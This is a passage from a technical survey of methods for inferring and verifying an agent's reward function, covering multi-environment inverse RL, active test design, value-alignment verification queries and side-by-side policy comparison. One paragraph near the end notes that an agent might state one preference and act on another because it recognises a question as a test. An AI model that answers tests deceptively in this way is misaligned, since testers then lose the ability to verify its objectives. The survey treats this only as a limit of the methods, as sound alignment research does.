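One policy alone leaves the value v of every state free. A second environment with the same reward has its own policy and its own values. The formula for the reward must give the same answer in both, so at a temperature of 1, for every state s and action a,

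log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The tester knows both policies, both discounts and both sets of transition probabilities, so only the values are unknown. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns. Once the tester has solved for the values, the formula gives the reward.

Whether the equations have a single solution depends on how different the environments are. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that a computer can check. The coefficients of the unknowns form a table with one row per equation and one column per unknown. The table's *rank* is the number of rows that carry independent information. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. It can't reach 2n, because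 adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. If the second environment is an exact copy of the first, the rank is only n, so a sufficiently different environment must add n − 1 independent equations.

This is often easy to achieve. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A pair of 100-cell grids also met the rank requirement when the agent's moves went wrong 40% of the time in one grid and 20% in the other.

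Passing the test doesn't guarantee a usable answer, though. Two grids that differ only in the fourth decimal place of their slip rates might have full rank, but small errors in the estimated policies would produce large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must also be *well conditioned*, meaning that small errors in the data lead only to small errors in the solution. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for when the tester has only estimated the transition probabilities.

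The two environments may differ only in the discount. The agent described earlier steps left from cell 5 in 90% of cases, either because the step itself is rewarding or because of where it leads. If the discount fell to zero, only the next step's reward would affect the agent's choice. It would still go left 90% of the time if the step itself is rewarding, but half the time if the reason is where the step leads. A tester can lower the effective discount by ending runs more often, provided the agent takes this into account.

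This method works only if the actions differ enough in where they lead. To check this, the tester subtracts each action's table of transition probabilities from the first action's and stacks the results. The stack must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. Cao and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

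No number of environments is enough to identify an agent's objective if part of the state is beyond the agent's influence. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. An agent might value every sunny day at 5 or at nothing. It can't change how many sunny days there are, so the two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every environment. If the agent ever gained control of the weather, they would lead to different behaviour.

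As long as the agent lacks that control, the tester can still predict what it will do. Rolland and colleagues show that the rewards inferred from two environments give optimal behaviour in a third exactly when watching the agent in the third would add nothing to what the tester knows about the reward. In a grid world with random wind, they never recovered the full reward. But after watching agents under four different wind patterns, they could train an optimal agent for new patterns, and further observations added nothing. They also couldn't recover the full reward in a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, where the rank was 552 instead of the required 799 because the firm can't influence shocks to its productivity. Yet the inferred reward predicted the firm's behaviour when those shocks became much larger. Knowing in advance that the reward was a weighted sum of three features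 made it fully identifiable.

### Choosing where the current estimate would do worst

The results of Cao and Rolland assume that the tester knows the agent's exact policy in each environment. In practice, a tester has a limited number of demonstrations and has to decide where to collect the next one. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where acting on current beliefs about the reward would lead to the worst performance. For each candidate environment, they find the policy with the lowest regret, averaged over the rewards that still seem plausible. They then pick the environment where that policy's average regret is highest.

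Suppose the tester considers A's and B's rewards equally likely and can add a detour to the corridor for an agent that starts in cell 5. With no detour, walking to x is best under both rewards, so the expected regret is zero. With a three-step detour, walking to x is still the safer policy and has an expected regret of 0.021. A nine-step detour raises the lowest possible expected regret to 0.114, the highest for any length, so the rule selects it. With a longer detour, x is worth so little that walking to y becomes the safer policy.

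Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer this measure to plain uncertainty because some uncertainty doesn't affect which policy is optimal. For example, a tester doesn't need to learn the reward in a corner that no optimal agent would ever visit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the highest expected regret is zero, optimizing the average of the plausible rewards gives an optimal policy in every available environment.

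In one example of the rule, a maze has three goals and several pools of lava. The demonstrator walks to the nearest goal, so any number of demonstrations in one maze would reveal only that goal. After three demonstrations in three chosen mazes, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava.

### Choosing where behaviour is most sensitive to the reward

This rule came without a guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give one for a different rule in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume an entropy-regularised agent, episodes of fixed length, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The tester has a finite set of environments and wants a reward estimate that works well even in the one where it does worst.

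Their measure of information is the curvature of the agent's highest achievable return, including its bonus for varied choices, as a function of the reward weights. The slope of this function for a given weight is the average amount of that feature the agent collects, so the curvature is the rate at which the agent's behaviour changes as the weight changes. If the curvature is zero, changing the weight doesn't change behaviour, and no number of demonstrations will reveal the weight.

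For an agent that chooses once between x and y, the curvature for the value of y is βp(1 − p)D². Here β is the inverse temperature, p is the probability of picking y, and D is the discount on y at that distance. With an inverse temperature of 20, B's choices give:

| Where B starts | Chance of picking y | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.009% | 0.0003 |
| Cell 5 | 9% | 0.55 |
| Cell 5, with a three-step detour to x | 70% | 1.47 |

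To measure B's value for y with the same precision, a tester would need about 4,400 times as many choices from cell 2 as from cell 5 with the detour. Choices are most informative when the agent is close to undecided and the difference in value between its options depends heavily on the unknown weight.

Curvatures from successive demonstrations add up. Villin and colleagues define the *information gain* of an environment by dividing the curvature it would add by the curvature the tester has already accumulated, using the combination of weights that makes this ratio largest. They prove that once the estimate is roughly right, the regret in any available environment is at most its information gain times a factor that is the same for every environment. The tester can therefore learn most from the environment where the estimate might fail worst.

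The information gain depends on the true reward, which the tester does not know. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm-up phase*, in which the tester cycles through all the environments until it has enough information about even the least-known part of the reward. In the *active phase*, the tester then uses its current estimate of the reward to calculate the information gain for each environment, collects demonstrations in the one with the largest gain, and updates the estimate.

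After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the guaranteed upper limit on the worst regret is proportional to 1/(nm), apart from logarithmic factors. This holds if the warm-up takes up no more than half the rounds and m isn't too large, since beyond some point more demonstrations in the same environment no longer improve the guarantee. A longer list of environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow the rate of improvement afterwards, which depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal between them. If the tester instead keeps cycling through the list, each redundant environment weakens the guarantee.

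The tester's predictions for an environment that isn't on the list may have a further error that more data can't remove. If a wall keeps the agent away from y in every available corridor, as in the earlier example, and someone later removes the wall, the tester's prediction may be badly wrong, however many walks it is based on. Villin and colleagues give an upper bound on this error, based on how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on the parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Choosing well from the list doesn't reduce the error, so the tester needs to add environments that reveal more of the reward.

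Villin and colleagues tested the selection rules on a simulated agent that chose exactly as their model assumes, so the results show how well the rules work under good conditions. One experiment used 100 random mazes of 49 cells with three goals of unknown value. A tester who followed the active rule from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst-case regret that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. With a warm-up of one third of the budget, the active method caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The version without a warm-up therefore did better, although the proof covers the version with one.

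A second experiment tested how well the inferred rewards carried over to new environments. The tester had ten training environments and 100 demonstrations, and Villin and colleagues then measured the worst regret over 1,000 environments that the tester had never used. In one case the ten were all about equally different from one another. In the other, some were similar and some were very unlike the rest. The figures are regrets multiplied by 100:

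| Choice of training environments | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Largest information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling, then largest information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Largest expected regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, copying behaviour without inferring a reward | 15.05 | 20.01 |

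When the environments all differed from one another equally, using several of them mattered far more than how the tester chose among them, and the active rule selected them about as evenly as cycling does. When some differed more than others, the choice mattered a great deal, and cycling did hardly better than copying behaviour from a single environment. The active rule then concentrated on environments that had much in common with the others, and on the one least like the rest.

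In the mazes, the active rule often selected layouts in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. These layouts can be informative because an entropy-regularised agent with nothing to pursue moves at random. If the agent moves at random throughout an open layout, all the cells it can reach must be equally rewarding to it. A hidden preference for one cell would make it drift toward that cell.

The same approach works in the corridor. Suppose the tester puts x behind a wall, so that the left end is worth nothing. With an inverse temperature of 5, A now goes right from cell 5, toward y, 50% of the time, C 77% and B 91%, compared with 5%, 15% and 36% in the open corridor. Telling A from C then takes less than half as many choices, because the agents' shared desire for x no longer hides the difference in how they value y. The test would be less helpful with agents that always choose optimally,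 because A would be indifferent between the two ends and might walk to y every time, as B and C would.

### What the design assumes

All these methods require the tester to have some control over the environment and the agent to know what has changed. B turns round at cell 5 only if it knows about the detour. If it follows the habit it formed in the old corridor, it will walk left, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it values y at less than 0.729. A person or a mouse may adapt after a few attempts, but a program whose policy stopped changing at the end of training may not. Training it further in the new corridor could change the objective the tester is trying to measure.

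The agent must also choose well, or at least make mistakes of a known kind. With methods that assume a perfect agent, a single slip, like the careless B's wrong turn in cell 6, can permanently rule out the true reward. Methods for entropy-regularised agents tolerate mistakes but require the tester to know the temperature. Villin and colleagues show that if the temperature is wrong, or the agent departs from the model in some other way, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to bonuses other than entropy that reward varied choices, though the tester still has to know which bonus applies.

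Finally, the agent must have the same reward in every environment. This assumption fails if, say, a mouse grows less hungry between one maze and the next, or a new wall frightens it. The tester can partly check the assumption. Cao and colleagues note that, from two sufficiently different environments, the tester can either determine the reward up to a constant or learn that no single reward fits both policies. With 18 states and 5 actions, the 90 equations have rank 35, so two policies that share a reward must satisfy 55 further conditions. An agent whose objective had changed would almost certainly violate some of them, but so would an agent with a constant objective that hadn't adapted to the new environment. The tester can't distinguish these two cases from the equations alone.

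## Short tests that ask the agent questions

A tester who already knows which objective the agent should have only needs to check that the agent's reward leads to acceptable behaviour. Suppose A's reward is the intended one, and only x and y carry reward. Measuring how much an agent values y to within 0.01 takes seven questions about gambles, but checking that it will walk to x from every cell takes one. The tester asks whether the agent would rather walk to x or to y from cell 9, where y is one step away and x is nine. An agent that prefers x there must value y at less than 0.430, so it will prefer x from every other cell too.

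*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of such tests and compares them to a driving test. The agent has finished learning, and the tester wants the shortest list of questions that separates acceptable from unacceptable agents. The tester writes the list once and can give it to any agent. With the methods in the previous section, the tester instead chooses each experiment based on what one particular agent has done so far.

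### What an agent has to do to pass

Brown and colleagues call a policy *ε-value aligned* in an environment if its regret under the tester's reward is at most ε from every state. Alignment is exact when ε is zero. Under A's reward, B has a regret of 0.478 from cell 7, so B is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 0.478. This is true however rarely B starts in cell 7, because the definition covers every state rather than an average over states. C is exactly aligned with A in the 11-cell corridor but not in the 21-cell one.

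Testing whether the agent's reward belongs to the consistent reward set of the tester's optimal policy isn't enough, because that set always includes the zero reward, under which any behavior is optimal. Rewards on the boundary of the set cause the same problem. For example, if an agent values y at exactly 0.9⁸, about 0.430, walking to x and walking to y are both optimal for it in cell 9.

The remedy is to require that, under the agent's reward, every action the tester considers best is strictly better than every action the tester considers inferior. Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, which in the corridor are reaching x and reaching y. For each state, each best action and each inferior action, the tester calculates how much of every feature an agent would collect, after discounting, if it took that action and then followed the tester's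 optimal policy. Subtracting the inferior action's amounts from the best action's gives one row of a table, Δ. If w′ is the list of the agent's weights, the agent passes when

Δw′ > 0,

meaning that every row, multiplied by the weights and added up, gives a positive number. The rewards that pass form the *aligned reward polytope*.

If A's reward is the intended one and no weights are negative, the test needs only the row for cell 9. In cells 1 to 8, a step to the right only delays x by two steps, so those rows are positive whenever x is worth anything. The row for cell 9, (0.387, −0.9), gives 0.387 for A, 0.027 for C and −0.333 for B, so A and C pass and B fails. The zero reward and the agent that is indifferent in cell 9 also fail, because the row gives exactly zero for both. If B's reward were the intended one, the test would need rows for cells 6 and 7, because B's policy sets both a lower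 and an upper bound on the value of y.

If the agent passes, the tester's policy is optimal for it, by the earlier argument about single departures. That policy's values are then the best the agent can achieve, and under them every inferior action is strictly worse. So no optimal policy for the agent ever takes an inferior action.

Failing the test proves less than passing it. Suppose two passages are equally short and the tester doesn't mind which one the agent takes, but the agent would rather stand still than take the left one. It always takes the right passage, so its behaviour is perfect, but it fails the question that compares the left passage with standing still.

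### How many questions the tester needs

The number of questions a test needs depends on what the agent can answer. Let k be the number of features and d the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in particular states | at most k | 2 |
| The values it assigns to states and actions | at most k(d + 1) | at most 4 |
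| Its preference between two paths | grows logarithmically with the accuracy required, if the paths are random | 1, if well chosen |

Asking the agent for its rewards in k suitable states gives k equations for the k weights. Asking for values also gives such equations, but the tester must first compute the reward in each state by subtracting the discounted value of whatever follows from the value of an action there. Asking which of two paths the agent prefers gives one inequality, like one row of Δ.

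In an example from Brown and colleagues, an agent has to cross an island to a green goal cell that gives a reward of 50. Each white cell subtracts 1 from the reward and each water cell subtracts 50. The test asks two preference questions. The first checks that the agent would rather go to the goal than wander over more white cells, and the second that it would rather cross white cells than water. Any agent that maximises some weighted sum of these three features and answers both questions correctly will behave optimally from every cell on the island.

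The tests above require an agent that can report its rewards or preferences. Many agents can only act, so the tester can only put them in a state and see what they do. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of these *action queries* gives certainty about an agent whose policy may be random. An agent that tosses a coin to choose each step has a 1/512 chance of passing one query in each of the corridor's nine cells. An agent that steps the wrong way from cell 9 once in a thousand visits, on average, has a 90% chance of passing a hundred queries there. The tester would need about 3,000 queries in that cell to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong step.

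### Which states to ask about

Even when certainty is out of reach, the tester can choose good states to ask about, and Brown and colleagues compared three rules for doing so. One comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), which defines a *critical state* as one where the best action is much better than the average action. A car on an empty road can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but when the car in front brakes hard, only one response is acceptable. The tester queries every state where the best action is better than the average action by more than a set threshold.

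The threshold is hard to set. Under A's reward, the gap is 0.194 in cell 9, and in the other cells it falls steadily from 0.086 in cell 1 to 0.041 in cell 8. A threshold of 0.1 selects only cell 9, which is the ideal test. A threshold of 0.2 selects no cells, while a threshold of 0.05 also selects cells 1 to 6, where B behaves exactly as A does.

Another rule uses ideas from *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose examples for a learner. It finds a small set of paths that would teach the tester's reward to an IRL program, hides the actions, and asks the agent to fill them in. The last rule removes the redundant rows from Δ and queries the agent only at the states that the remaining rows come from.

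Brown and colleagues tested agents with randomly drawn wrong rewards in random grid worlds, and measured accuracy as the share of these agents that failed. Asking for weights or preferences caught all of them. The machine-teaching rule caught nearly all but needed many queries. The rule based on Δ needed far fewer queries but missed a few more agents. The critical-states rule needed the most queries, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complex, because many states matter for the same reason.

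Huang and colleagues wanted to show people the states that a robot treats as critical, so that they could decide whether to trust it. In an experiment with 72 participants and the video game Pong, a wrong action in a critical state sharply lowered trust, but a critical state missing from the robot's list did not lower it significantly. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to spot a wrong objective by inspection, because often the only sign that an agent doesn't care about something is a state missing from its list.

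### When the tester can't write the reward down

People usually can't state their reward as a list of weights, so Brown and colleagues tried building the test from a person's comparisons in a driving simulator. The person sees pairs of paths for a car and picks the better path in each pair. A program then discards duplicates, pairs whose estimated values differ by less than ε, and comparisons that follow from the others. The remaining comparisons become the test, and an agent passes if it answers them as the person did.

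With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them kept only six of the 100 original comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Brown and colleagues counted a candidate reward as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on all the usable questions from a pool of more than a thousand, which the same procedure had generated. This shows that six questions can replace a thousand similar ones. They didn't check how an agent with the candidate reward would drive in situations that the thousand questions didn't cover.

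A pilot study with real preferences reached 72% accuracy at the best setting of ε, on a set of candidates chosen so that roughly half were aligned. Brown and colleagues supplied the preferences themselves. They labelled a candidate reward as aligned if the drive it produced looked reasonable. They admit that this is unjustified, because it ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches. Some of the test's errors may therefore be errors in the labels. A reward that differs from the intended one only in rare states would be labelled aligned, and a test that correctly rejected it would be counted as wrong.

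### Two constructed environments

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two environments to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states, whatever its actions and transitions. The number of environments needed to learn the reward from scratch grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

The construction gives the agent the same choice as before, between staying in its current state forever and gambling on the best state at the risk of the worst. In one environment, the tester sets the probability of reaching the best state slightly below the current state's intended reward (on a scale from 0 to 1), so an aligned agent should stay in every state. In the other, the probability is slightly above that reward, so an aligned agent should always gamble. If an agent stays everywhere in the first environment and gambles everywhere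 in the second, its reward is within the chosen margin of the intended reward in every state.

The margin is ε(1 − γ)/2. An error of that size at every step adds up to at most ε/2 over a run. In the worst case, the error makes the best policy look worse by ε/2 and the agent's policy look better by ε/2, so the agent's policy is at most ε worse than the best one. The margin depends on the discount γ, so the tester has to set the margin for the most patient agent that the result should cover.

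Suppose C's reward is the intended one, the discount is 0.9 and the tester tolerates a regret of 0.2. The margin is then 0.01, so an agent in y should turn down a 39% chance of x and accept a 41% chance. A accepts both gambles and B turns both down, so each fails one question. The tester needs two questions instead of seven because they know where the threshold should be and only have to check either side of it.

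The proof makes severe assumptions: the tester knows the intended reward of every state exactly, can move the agent from any state to any other, and sees the agent's whole policy in both environments. A tester who sees one choice at a time would need 2,044 starts for 1,024 states. That is fewer than the roughly 9,200 needed to learn the reward, but the number still grows with the number of states. The proof also implicitly excludes an agent that is indifferent to everything, which could pass by accident.

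The test also requires the agent to choose perfectly. An aligned agent is nearly indifferent between the options in both questions, so it can fail by choosing an option that is only slightly worse. If C chose with an inverse temperature of 5, it would answer each of the two questions about y correctly only about 60% of the time.

### Choosing the most informative question

For agents that make mistakes, a good question is one that the agent finds easy but whose answer the tester can't predict. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that *expected information gain* captures both properties. It measures how much an answer will reduce the tester's uncertainty, on average, and it equals

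H(answer) − average of H(answer | objective).

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the tester. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the tester knew the agent's objective, averaged over the objectives the tester considers possible.

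Suppose the tester thinks A and B are equally likely, and the agent chooses once between x and y with an inverse temperature of 5. In cell 5, A picks y 5% of the time and B picks it 36% of the time, so the tester expects y about 20% of the time. The entropy of that forecast is 0.728 bits. The entropy is 0.285 bits for A's choice and 0.940 bits for B's, an average of 0.612. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.116 bits. In cell 8, the same calculation gives 0.984 − 0.648 = 0.336 bits, almost three times as much.

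| Cell | A picks y | B picks y | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 0.04 bits |
| 5 | 5% | 36% | 0.12 bits |
| 7 | 8% | 63% | 0.26 bits |
| 8 | 10% | 75% | 0.34 bits |
| 9 | 13% | 84% | 0.41 bits |

In cell 8, it typically takes about four choices to move from even odds to 100 to 1 if the agent is B, and about five if it is A. In cell 5, it takes about ten for B and seventeen for A. If the agents chose perfectly, one question in cell 7, 8 or 9 would yield a full bit, enough to identify the agent, while questions in cells 1 to 6 would yield no information.

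The tester can use the same measure to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected gain, and prove that the tester should stop as soon as every question's penalty exceeds its expected gain. Once the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of B, another question in cell 8 yields only 0.013 bits.

An older rule leaves out the second term. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a program generate pairs of driving paths and ask people which they preferred. The program chose the pairs whose answers would remove the most volume from the set of possible rewards. It learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions, and Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds it needs.

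But Bıyık and colleagues found that, when answers are noisy, the highest-scoring question under this rule is a choice between two identical paths. Questions score higher when the tester expects the answers to be more evenly split, and a choice between identical paths splits them exactly evenly. In the corridor, "x or x?" scores 0.5 and the question in cell 9 scores 0.4994. The rule worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck before it found the highest-scoring question. Under expected information gain, "x or x?" scores zero.

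*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared two rules for choosing questions, volume removal and information gain, by having participants answer fifteen questions chosen by each. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. In simulations, information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and so to faster learning.

### What one answer says about other states

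A short test works only if the agent's answer in one state gives information about other states. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) demonstrated this with the first method that lets an IRL program choose which states to query. The program keeps a probability distribution over rewards, works out which choices each reward implies, and queries the agent's action in the state where those choices vary most.

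On a line of 21 points from −1 to 1, with the reward highest near 0.15, the program asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is close to a binary search. In a grid of 225 cells where only the position of a single goal was unknown, it needed about a third as many answers as random questioning did. But in a grid of 100 cells where each cell could have any reward, choosing the questions had no apparent advantage over asking at random. Lopes and colleagues explain that such rewards can produce any policy, so an answer in one cell doesn't restrict what the agent will do in the next. The goal search, the six-question driving test and the two-question island test are all short because the tester has assumed that a few features explain all of the agent's choices.

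### Asking about situations that haven't happened

A question can also be about a state that the agent has never visited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A train driver can stay on the current track or divert onto another, and there may be people on either. One objective is to minimise the number of people harmed, and the other forbids diverting harm onto anyone. The two agree when one of the tracks is empty, or when the other track has more people on it. They disagree only when the other track has some people on it, but fewer than the track ahead. If such cases are rare, questions about ordinary journeys will not distinguish the two objectives.

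In Reddy and colleagues' method, a program learns a person's objective by asking that person questions. The program first learns how the environment works, then generates sequences of events for the person to judge. Some are sequences on which several copies of its reward model disagree. Others are those the model rates highest, which may show that it rewards the wrong things. The rest are those it rates lowest and those least like anything the program has asked about before.

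In one test, programs had to learn about a goal and a trap in opposite corners of a square by questioning a simulated person who always answered correctly. In training, the agent started near the goal and rarely went near the trap. Programs that asked only about real training runs never learned that the trap was bad, and when their agents later started next to it, 75% ended up inside. The program that asked about situations it had made up identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

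Invented questions can also be too strange to answer. Reddy and colleagues let the program balance how realistic a question was against how informative it was, and the best balance depended on the task. Allowing impossible sequences was essential in the square, which they had designed so that such sequences would help. In a car-racing game, where training and testing were alike, using only feasible sequences worked best.

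### Guarantees for noisy answers

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that the tester will end up with a good policy after a known number of questions, which none of these methods for imperfect agents did. The policy must be *probably approximately correct*, meaning that, given everything the tester has seen, its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

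Their rule is to ask in the state where the answer will give the most information about whether the current policy is making a costly mistake. They prove that until a policy meets the standard, there is always a state where asking yields at least a fixed minimum of information. The tester's initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must eventually end.

The bound is very loose. For the nine cells of the corridor, with an inverse temperature of 5 and both ε and δ set to 0.1, it comes to about 12 million questions. In practice, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same standard within 50 questions in random grids of 100 cells. That weighting suits a tester who cares about typical performance, but it leads to fewer questions about rarely visited states, where two objectives may differ.

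Bajgar and colleagues also show how earlier rules for choosing questions can fail. The rule of Lopes and colleagues can select a state where the best action is already certain, and only the size of its advantage is in doubt, over one where the best action is unknown. Another rule selects the state where the agent's actions are hardest to predict. In a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the agent's choices there are completely random. This rule selected the jail for every question and gained no information, while both information-based rules that Bajgar and colleagues propose found the optimal policy within ten questions in all 16 trials.

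Which uncertainty to reduce depends on what the tester wants. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) also notes that questions aimed at the reward's parameters can be a poor way to improve behaviour. Separating A from C doesn't help a tester find a good policy for the eleven-cell corridor, but it does help predict behaviour in a longer one. For that purpose, Bajgar and colleagues offer a second rule, which maximises information about the reward itself. Both rules assume that the tester knows the agent's inverse temperature.

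### Missing features, false answers and unlisted rivals

An agent can pass the test while caring about something that isn't among the tester's features. In the maze example, where the agent might want doors or red things, an agent that wants red things will pass if the tester's only feature is reaching a door and every door in the test is red. Brown and colleagues regard shared features as their biggest assumption. They point out that features can be very complex, and that robots can sometimes detect that a person's input doesn't fit the features they have and ask for more. But that helps a robot that lacks one of the person's features, whereas the problem here is that the tester lacks one of the agent's.

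A partial remedy is to ask more questions than are needed to solve for the weights. With two features, two reward questions determine the weights, so a third answer that doesn't fit shows that a feature is missing. This works only if the missing feature varies among the states in the test.

An agent's answers may also not match its actions. The proofs for reward, value and preference questions assume that both come from the same reward function. An agent might say that it prefers x from cell 9 and then walk to y, because it is bad at describing its own behaviour or because it recognises the question as a test. The tester can check by starting the agent in cell 9 and watching. But questions are most useful for situations the tester can't stage, and there the tester has to assume that an agent whose answers matched its actions elsewhere would still act as it says.

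The tester's list of rivals may also be incomplete. Suppose the tester compares only A and B by asking a hundred questions in cell 8, and the agent is really C. C picks y there about 37% of the time, between A's 10% and B's 75%. Each y favours B and each x favours A. These effects nearly cancel on average, but chance can still move the odds far towards A or B. In roughly three cases out of four, the tester finishes with odds of at least 100 to 1 in favour of one of them, although the agent is neither.

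The raw count would have revealed the mistake. A should pick y about 10 times in 100 and B about 75 times, so 37 fits neither. A tester should therefore check both whether the favoured objective beats its rivals and whether it predicts the answers well. Even this check fails if the agent's real objective differs from the listed ones only on some third object, z. A and B give the same answers to every question about z, so those questions have zero expected information gain and the rule never selects them.

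## Running two policies side by side

A tester who can run both agents doesn't need a list of possible objectives. Even if the agents differ over an object z that the tester never thought of, a side-by-side run will reveal the difference once it reaches a state where z leads them to act differently, but such a state is hard to reach.

### The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) try to help people choose between two trained agents, such as two self-driving cars. Existing tools made a separate video of each agent's most important moments. One of them, HIGHLIGHTS, picks states where an agent's best action is much better than its second-best, similar to the critical states of the previous section. But two good agents often act alike in those states, so their videos can look the same even if their policies differ widely elsewhere.

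Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs the two agents together:

1. One agent leads. It plays an episode, always taking the action it rates highest.
2. In every state the leader enters, the program checks which action the other agent would take.
3. If the actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the other agent play on from there for a few steps (five in one test game, ten in another). It compares where this agent ends up with where the leader gets to in the same number of steps.
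4. The program then goes back to the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
5. After ten episodes the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states the run visits.

This comparison can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial, as when two cars overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The program ranks each disagreement by the difference in value between the last states the two agents reach. To value a state, it rescales each agent's value estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' ratings. The video shows the five highest-ranked disagreements that don't overlap too much.

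A disagreement ranks highest when both agents' estimates favour the same outcome. This works well for finding the better player, but less well for finding different objectives. Suppose A and B start in cell 7 of the corridor and each takes two steps, so that A reaches cell 5 and B reaches cell 9. On the rescaled values, A rates these cells at 0.66 and 0.43, while B rates them at 0.27 and 0.57. Adding the two agents' values gives 0.92 for cell 5 and 1.00 for cell 9. The agents' opposite preferences nearly cancel, so the disagreement scores only 0.08 on a scale that goes up to 2.

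Amitai and Amir ran two user studies. In the first, 74 people watched videos of three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each participant saw either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos and picked the better player in each of the three pairs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on every pair, and the largest p-value was 0.018. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog leaping between logs.

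The second study is closer to the problem of telling objectives apart because its agents, which drove on a busy highway, had different reward functions. One earned reward for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for distance from nearby cars, and a third for speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. After watching both kinds of video, 45 participants judged which agent in a pair showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS led to better answers for one of the two pairs (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. It had no clear advantage for the other pair. The studies are good evidence that DISAGREEMENTS videos help people spot the better player, but only weak evidence that they help people identify an agent's objective.

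### Which disagreements matter

An agent facing a wall stays where it is whether it pushes forward or stands still. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by making the earlier definition of a diverging state more exact. The policies must act differently in that state, meaning that either their most probable actions differ, or those actions are the same but their probabilities differ by more than a set threshold. The states that follow must also differ in one of these two ways.

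The thresholds matter for agents that choose probabilistically. In the earlier example of a single choice from cell 5, A picks x 95% of the time and B picks it 64% of the time. Both pick x most often, but a threshold of 0.3 would still mark the state as diverging.

At each diverging state, Yao and colleagues' program splits the run in two and follows each policy separately, splitting again at later diverging states. It can therefore reach states that one agent would enter only if the other had made an earlier choice for it. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of splits, so the user sets a limit. A simple classifier then summarises the diverging states as rules. For A and B, the single rule "the cell number is above 6" would be enough.

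Even a diverging state may reflect a difference in skill. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, collect disagreements in much the same way as Amitai and Amir, then keep only those that meet three conditions:

- On average, the agents strongly favour their own chosen actions over the alternatives.
- They assign similar values to the state where they disagree.
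- After ten more steps, each agent assigns a similar value to the state its own policy has reached.

If two agents have equal prospects and do equally well by their own standards but take different routes, they probably have different preferences. If one ends up much worse off by its own standards, it is probably less skilled.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this filter on a simulated car that had to merge into a lane occupied by another car. It could slow down and merge behind the other car, or speed up and merge in front. They trained a safe policy, which merged behind, and four others whose rewards put increasing weight on progress. They wanted the filter to detect differences between policies with different preferences, but to find none between two policies trained in the same way, or between a fully trained policy and one with a tenth of the training. The table shows how many of the disagreements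 found in 1,000 episodes passed the filter.

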